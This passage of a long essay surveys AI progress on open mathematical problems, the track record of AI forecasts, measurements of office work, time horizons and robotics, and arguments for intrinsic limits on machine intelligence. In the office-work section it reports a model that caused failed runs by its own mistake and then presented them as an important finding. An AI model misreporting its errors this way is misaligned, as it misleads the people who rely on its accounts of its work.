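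| VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP | About 1979 | Settled in November | About 47 |

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. It remains unsolved, though it is newer than three of the solved problems. Six chosen cases cannot establish a trend, but they show that the oldest problems are not always the last to be solved.

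The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it also reflects neglect. On Christmas Day 2025 an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, announced that AI had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had published a solution himself in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of the Erdős problems listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Epoch AI objected that such successes are hard to interpret when nobody knows how seriously people had tried to solve the problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes its remedy, a fixed list of open problems that mathematicians sort by significance beforehand.

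Some problems were also hard for people because of how mathematicians divide up their field. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts, found that OpenAI's model had used a favourite technique of his, along with two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Few people know both a technique like this and the distant problem it would solve, but a language model trained on the whole literature has at least read about both. The number of years a problem had stayed open for this reason was therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be for a machine.

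### What the 3,600 failures show

The October model produced no published result on about 3,600 of the problems it tried. This is good evidence that most open problems were beyond that model with the computing it had, but weaker evidence about what the next model or a longer attempt could solve. The result on the zeros, for example, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. Even so, the model stopped at 7/8, and another company's model helped reach 1/2 within weeks.

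Some failures depend on how people word the question. Barreto and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, but did better when they made the problem sound easier than it was. Anyone who had tried only the honest wording would have recorded a failure that did not reflect what the model could do.

The success rate also depends on the list. In May 2026 a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had reported 45 percent in an announcement before October, and then 9 percent for the much longer October list. These figures come from different models and different selections of problems, so they don't show a trend. A better test would be to give the 3,600 failures to each new model. If they were a random mixture of hard and very hard problems, each model should solve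 a steady share of them. If there were an intrinsic limit, the same problems would remain unsolved every time.

### How far mathematics stands for other work

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

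Checking turns an unreliable problem solver into a reliable one. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 50. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.87

When about two of a model's 100 attempts are correct, its owner needs a way to check answers to find those two and discard the rest. Checkable answers also made possible the reward-based training behind these models. Epoch AI built its list from problems with checkable answers, and each comes with a program that can test a proposed solution.

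A failed attempt at a proof also uses only computing time. A company can try 4,000 problems and fail at 3,600 without harming anyone, but it cannot teach an AI surgery or driving by letting it fail that often on real patients and roads. The 2026 results are therefore a fair guide to other work that a machine can test quickly and cheaply, such as some kinds of programming, but a poor guide to running a business, where outcomes may take years to appear and have many causes.

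Even mathematics includes work that no program checks. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person must still check that the statement is the intended one. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on the Erdős problems, complains of 100- to 200-page papers that nobody, including the people who posted them, has read or will read. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but he thought that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would be able to do much more with them, and that some of this would be useful. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to others, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure that work.

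### Forecasts of human-level AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after their own forecast, whichever decade they were writing in. Armstrong and colleagues also report that the forecasts did not converge on any date, and that experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's. This roughly fits research on expert judgement, which finds that experts tend to do well when they get quick and frequent feedback, since somebody who forecasts AGI twenty years ahead gets no such feedback.

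The study shows that such forecasts contain little information, which is as much a reason to distrust late dates as early ones.

In 2016, Muehlhauser examined the common argument that people should discount today's AI forecasts because the field has been repeatedly overhyped. He found only limited support for it, because the history showed one main period of hype about human-level machines, from 1956 to about 1973. Experts then became cautious. In the collection of forecasts he studied, only three individual forecasts of human-level AI dated from 1971 to 1992, and all three were extrapolations of trends in computing power. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI.

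The collection is also narrow. Of its 65 forecasts, 5 came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the pattern. A collection of forecasts from machine-learning researchers, for example, might have looked quite different.

Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful person could have resisted the early optimism, and some people did. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky said he would bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later gave up on speech recognition, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon expected that the next ten or twenty years would bring remarkable progress from heuristic programs, but nothing spectacular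 from neural networks without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. Muehlhauser guessed that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admitted he could not know this, since he already knew what had happened.

### Forecasts that were too slow

From 2021 on, several groups collected forecasts about specific tests. Such forecasts are much easier to check than forecasts of AGI. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best program then scored about 7 percent on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found the 52 percent figure surprisingly high. But in June 2022 Google's model Minerva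 scored 50.3 percent, about three years ahead of the forecast.

Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, who created MATH, had been more pessimistic. They extended the trend in existing models and calculated that a network would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (connection strengths) to score 40 percent. Minerva had 540 billion, about 200 billion trillion times fewer. Its developers had trained a language model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. Hendrycks and his colleagues had said that progress would probably need new methods, and their figure was a reasonable estimate of how hard the test was for the existing methods.

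The forecasters did better on Steinhardt's other tests. They were too cautious about MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57 percent when the result was 67.5 percent. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of whether image recognition survives small malicious changes to a picture.

In a 2022 forecasting exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI tests that the Institute checked in 2025, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent,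 and experts 24.6 percent.

Skill at forecasting other subjects was evidently not enough to forecast AI progress well. Superforecasters often start from how fast things have changed in the past. This usually works well, but here it led them to predict slower progress than the experts did. But the four tests are related because they come from one field, so this is closer to one large error than to four separate errors.

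In a 2016 survey, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Their median answer was 43 years, or about 2059. The survey's standard also required AI to choose the theorems. AI met the proof requirement in 2026, more than thirty years before the median estimate, but people chose most of the problems it solved that year, so it has not fully met the standard. Early in 2026, Epoch AI was still discussing with the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and carry a million-dollar prize each.

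A few forecasts were close. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted in 2019 that machines would match the best human mathematicians at solving problems within ten years, and he later changed the date to 2026. Gowers wrote around 2000 that computers would completely change pure mathematics "during the next century", according to The Decoder. He was also right, but the hundred-year range made his forecast hard to get wrong.

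### Forecasts that were too fast

Optimists still made many mistakes, in the 1960s and later. By 1970 I. J. Good had moved his forecast for machines that take over science from 1978 to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do their work better within five years. Ten years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. Brin's promise about driverless cars and Simon's predictions were also too optimistic.

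The researchers in the 2016 survey were too pessimistic about theorems but too optimistic about laundry. The median researcher expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do it by then. The respondents therefore misjudged which tasks were hard, much as Mitchell and Moravec would have predicted, rather than being optimistic or pessimistic in general.

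In one of the earliest forecasts, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a program would fool an average questioner into thinking it was human at least 30 percent of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. No program did so convincingly by 2000. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who questioned a human and the language model GPT-4.5 side by side picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Turing's fifty-year forecast was about 25 years too early, which makes it one of the better long-range predictions in the field.

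| Forecast | Made in | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, programs that pass for human in a short conversation | 1950 | About 2000 | 2025 at the latest |
| Good, machines take over the hardest science | 1962 | 1978 | Not by 2026 |
| AI researchers, a robot that folds laundry as a shop worker does | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| AI researchers, theorems for top journals | 2016 | About 2059 | 2026, for problems that people chose |
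| Steinhardt's forecasters, about 50 percent on MATH | 2021 | 2025 | 2022 |
| Experts, gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Superforecasters, the same | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |

### Which mistakes get counted

Reviewers can score an AGI forecast as too early once its date has passed, but they can't score one as too late until AGI exists. Suppose 100 people in 2000 forecast the date of an event that will happen in 2040. Half say 2020 and half say 2060, so the group is unbiased. A reviewer in 2026 will find 50 forecasts that were too early and none that were too late, and may conclude that forecasters are always too optimistic. Every review of AGI forecasts so far has had this problem.

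Forecasts about tasks that machines have already mastered are biased in the opposite direction, because they include every case in which AI succeeded sooner than expected but leave out tasks that forecasters wrongly thought would be finished by now. People who write test questions also tend to pick tests that are neither hopeless nor nearly solved, where fast progress is most likely to show.

Retelling further distorts the record. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including jobs in rough physical surroundings. People keep repeating the quotation because it sounds foolish out of context. In 2026 the incentives favor overstating success instead, since AI companies announce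 the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they don't.

The best protection is to fix the questions in advance and report every answer, as Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute did. But their results cover only a few years of very fast progress, and nobody ran a comparable exercise in the 1970s, when it would probably have shown that forecasters were too optimistic.

### When difficulty persisted

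Difficulty was fairly predictable while people kept working on a problem in the same way. For two centuries, human mathematicians settled famous conjectures at a slow and apparently steady rate. The trend implying that a model would need 10<sup>35</sup> parameters for MATH might also have held if nobody had changed how models were trained.

Past difficulty predicted later difficulty much less well once the method changed. Someone who used AI Impacts' half-life in late 2024 would have given each famous problem a 1.4 percent chance of being solved within two years. That was sensible for any one problem, but it would have been a serious mistake to treat the problems as independent and so expect one or two solutions out of 100. Progress on all of them had depended on the abilities of human mathematicians, and a machine with different abilities solved many of them within months.

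Some tasks stayed hard even after researchers changed methods. Neural networks also replaced hand-written rules in robotics and image recognition, but getting robots to fold laundry took longer than researchers expected, and small changes to a picture could still easily fool the networks. Such tasks involve physical objects, rare events or someone trying to make the machine fail, and developers have no quick test of success like the one Lean provides for mathematical proofs.

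## Whether the failures that remain look like limits

In 1965, programs could not translate a page of Russian or recognise a smudged letter. In late 2026, AI's main shortcomings are in open-ended office work, handling objects and learning on the job. A critic who takes these as signs of an intrinsic limit needs either evidence that they are not shrinking or an argument that does not depend on AI's track record.

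### Office work

Epoch AI's staff have tested models on tasks from their own jobs, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in October with six models and 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

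The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so that score does not mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered one.

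On 17 November, Epoch published results for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's gained none. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

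Picking out what matters is close to one of the abilities Dreyfus thought programs lacked. Today's models can do it without a programmer's help, but not reliably enough for Epoch. This weakness looks more like a difference of degree than a barrier, though it is striking that it has lasted through such a large change of method.

AI agents have also improved on tests of paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept an agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the test came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Scale AI, which helped create the test, found that 45.6 percent of the failed submissions were below a professional standard, and 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed, including cut-off videos and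 empty folders. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more of the projects.

The typical mistakes have changed too. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He still sees important gaps, but writes that they are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. His definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs, so it is easier to meet than the one used here.

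A new test can make AI look much less capable. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a set of expert tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12 percent. Fourteen specialist companies helped write the 206 tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The low score shows that the models still cannot do a great deal of expert work, but the test is less than two months old, so it cannot show whether the gap is closing.

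Test writers also drop tasks that models have mastered. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A list of AI's current failures therefore can't show how fast AI is improving. Finding out whether a shortfall is shrinking requires following the same task over time.

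### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follows a large set of mostly software tasks in this way. Its researchers first measure or estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each task. They then fit a curve to each model's results, which has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

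| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models, on a new set of tasks | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The latest comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

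The individual horizon estimates are imprecise. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March she thought this much too low. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, close to her January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

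The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and this possible bias remains untested.

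Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes a person by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so extending models' time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had passed the easier range by early 2025, and their horizons have kept growing since.

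The main doubt is whether these results carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people it times are new to each task. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can use automatic checks to train models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's trend. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. He found that OpenAI's figure rose between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

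METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier. Judgment has therefore improved too, though METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

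### Robots and learning on the job

Robots are further behind. In a 2025 competition with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning program scored 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robot had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The robot had learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the amount of work it finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The shortfall was shrinking, but the robot had practised the jobs it demonstrated, and they were only a few of the hundreds in a household.

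Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity from videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video does not record what they sense. Developers of speech and image recognition had decades of recordings to use, but nobody has a comparable collection of touch data. If Brooks is right, today's robots are limited by how they are trained and by the equipment and data available, and better sensors and many recordings of touch could remove those limits.

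Learning during use is harder to measure. Developers normally fix a language model's connection strengths before they release it. The model can use what is in the current conversation and write notes for later, but it does not become more skilled over months as an employee does. METR's comparison leaves out the employee's advantage, because the people METR times are also new to the project.

The ARC-AGI-3 test measures learning over a short period. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best models scored below 1 percent. By October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with a different adapter connecting it to the games, as EconoTimes (2026) reports. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores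 shows how much a failure can depend on the software around a model. But the games are short, so mastering one does not show that a model could learn a profession.

### What a proof of a limit would need

A shortfall that is shrinking now could stop shrinking later, so these measurements cannot rule out a limit. Some critics argue for a limit from mathematics or philosophy instead. To show that machines will never match people, their argument has to cover every method, including those not yet invented. It must not also apply to brains, which already do what it rules out for machines. Critics should also name a task that machines will never do, so that other people can check. The perceptron theorem covered every choice of weights and identified the tasks, but it applied only to machines with a single adjustable layer.

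### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In 2024 Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues published what they called a formal proof that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in a realistic amount of time. Their claim is that the problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

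They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, and she can draw examples of situations and of how people behave in them from a source D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates her task. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

P(A's behaviour suits the situation) ≥ (number of suitable behaviours) / (number of possible behaviours) + ε(n)

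The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit the situation, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. The margin ε may be small, but as the problem size n grows, it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, so the claim that she cannot succeed sounds very strong.

The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

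1. Someone supplies a source of examples, each with a yes or no label, and guarantees one of two things. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which is true.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that problems of this kind are at least as hard as a large class of famously difficult ones. Nearly all experts believe that no fast method solves that whole class, though nobody has proved it.
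3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked for every source of examples. She could apply it to the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and otherwise none would.
4. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist if the experts are right.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the mistake in the third step. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D as a source of human behaviour in Dr. Ingenia's task, but their proof allows D to be any source from which a computer can quickly draw examples. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from all such sources, something computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. For instance, a source could label its examples with a code designed to be unbreakable. The proof does not show that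 human behaviour is one of the sources from which learning is slow.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences are mostly grammatical. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure can succeed where a learner without that bias would fail. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" leaves every step of the proof unchanged. The proof would then show that no fast method can learn to classify those photographs, but AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. The same kind of substitution would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

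To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove from that description that the behaviour is slow to learn. Guerzhoy considers an attempt based on calculations that people can carry out but whose results are very hard to predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. A learner could not imitate this part of human behaviour unless its examples included the key or the working, but without those a person could not predict the result either. Someone repairing the proof would have to find behaviour that is both impossible to learn and important for intelligence.

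Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they were not arguing that a human-like machine is impossible in principle. Their proof would have covered every method of learning from examples, but they don't identify anything people do that machines could not learn.

### The argument from complex systems

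Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith set out a broader argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose main claim the later paper on the same theme repeats. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, made up of the brain and the rest of the body.
2. To build a machine with the same ability, engineers would need a mathematical model of that system that a computer can run.
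3. No mathematical model of such a system is accurate enough. Its parts and the relations between them keep changing, its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, and it never settles into a pattern from which one could take representative samples.
4. Therefore no computer will have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith apply the third step to neural networks as well. A network learns from past examples, so it works well only if future cases resemble them. A conversation can turn in a direction that no earlier conversation took, and they conclude that no collection of examples can prepare a machine for such a turn.

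The second step is the weakest. Developers built language models without a mathematical model of the brain, just as designers built aircraft without one of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith are right that some systems cannot be predicted in detail. Nobody can forecast the weather in a particular town two months ahead, for example. But a computer can simulate realistic weather without matching the real weather on any given day. Similarly, an intelligent program needs to give good answers, but they need not match those of a particular person.

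The third step also seems to apply to people, who learn from the past and meet new situations. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a living brain keeps changing in response to its surroundings, while a trained network does not. That would be a reason to expect trained networks to have trouble learning during use, and today's models are weak at this. But a machine that kept learning would not have this weakness, so their claim would apply only to programs that stop learning after training.

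Unlike van Rooij and colleagues, Landgrebe and Smith name particular tasks, and their book argues that machines will not master human language. Three years later, most of the questioners in Jones and Bergen's experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human. Those conversations lasted only five minutes, which is too short to show mastery, and Landgrebe and Smith can point to longer and more demanding conversations. Their theory fits the current pattern, in which models do best on well-defined tasks and worst on open-ended ones, but it does not explain why the open-ended scores are rising.

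### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument for an intrinsic limit is older than most AI research. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that fixed rules cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. For any formal system F (a list of axioms and rules that a computer could apply) that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, he showed how to write an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

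The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules corresponds to some system F, so it can never prove its own G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, and the same holds for any other machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a later book.

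The standard answer, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only

if F is consistent, then G

and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that F is consistent. For a simple system this may be reasonable, but nobody could check it for a set of rules as complicated as those of a human mind. Even experts make mistakes about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, trusted his own axioms for years before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

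People also hold inconsistent beliefs, and a machine may do the same. Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent system can prove. Alan Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." A computer running a language model follows exact rules, but the sentences it produces can contradict each other, so they are not theorems of a consistent system.

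The same argument applies to Lucas. He cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", because he would contradict himself by doing so. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. A machine's failure to prove its own Gödel sentence doesn't make it less intelligent than people, just as this limit doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than his readers.

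Penrose replied that he was talking about the conclusions mathematicians reach together after careful checking, which he considered reliable. He inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Few physicists or neuroscientists accept this. If it were true, the limit would apply to computers but not to a machine that used the same process.

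Lucas and Penrose try to cover every possible program, which makes their argument more ambitious than van Rooij's. But the only task they identify is recognising the truth of a specially constructed statement about oneself, and no job requires that. Gödel's theorem also applies to the computers that run Claude, yet Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

### What today's sceptics of language models claim

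The most prominent critics of language models do not think machines have an intrinsic limit. Yann LeCun has called these models a dead end on the way to human-level AI, but he has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which are neural networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of actions.

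One of his arguments concerns the amount of information in text. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

This is roughly as much data as developers use to train a large language model, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn from more than words. His calculation helps explain why robots lag behind programs that write, but it does not show which intellectual tasks need sensory data. In January 2022 he said he thought no language model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

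He has also argued that errors build up. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being a mistake, the chance that an answer contains no mistakes is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens. The arithmetic is correct, but LeCun assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models now check their work, run tests and correct earlier steps. METR has also found that they can complete increasingly long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's assumption.

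Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, wrote the 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He thinks language models cannot reason reliably on their own and that developers should combine them with symbolic AI. In 2025 he argued that the newest models had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run computer code, which is a symbolic tool. The best mathematical results of 2026 also relied on a symbolic program, the Lean proof checker. These systems give his view some support. They also make it harder to test the claim that language models will stall, because if a model with a proof checker no longer counts as a language model, its successes are no evidence against the claim.

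Marcus has been more willing than most critics to say what would change his mind. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not do at least three of five things by the end of 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
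- Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Models have made great progress on the last of these and now write Lean versions of long proofs, but Marcus asked for a machine that could convert any proof. The cook looks furthest away, because it needs dexterity that robots still lack. His list is a better test than a general prediction that progress will stop, because people can check each item.

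If language models stop improving at office work and another design succeeds at it, LeCun and Marcus will have been right that language models are limited. That success would count against Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that any computer could do such work.
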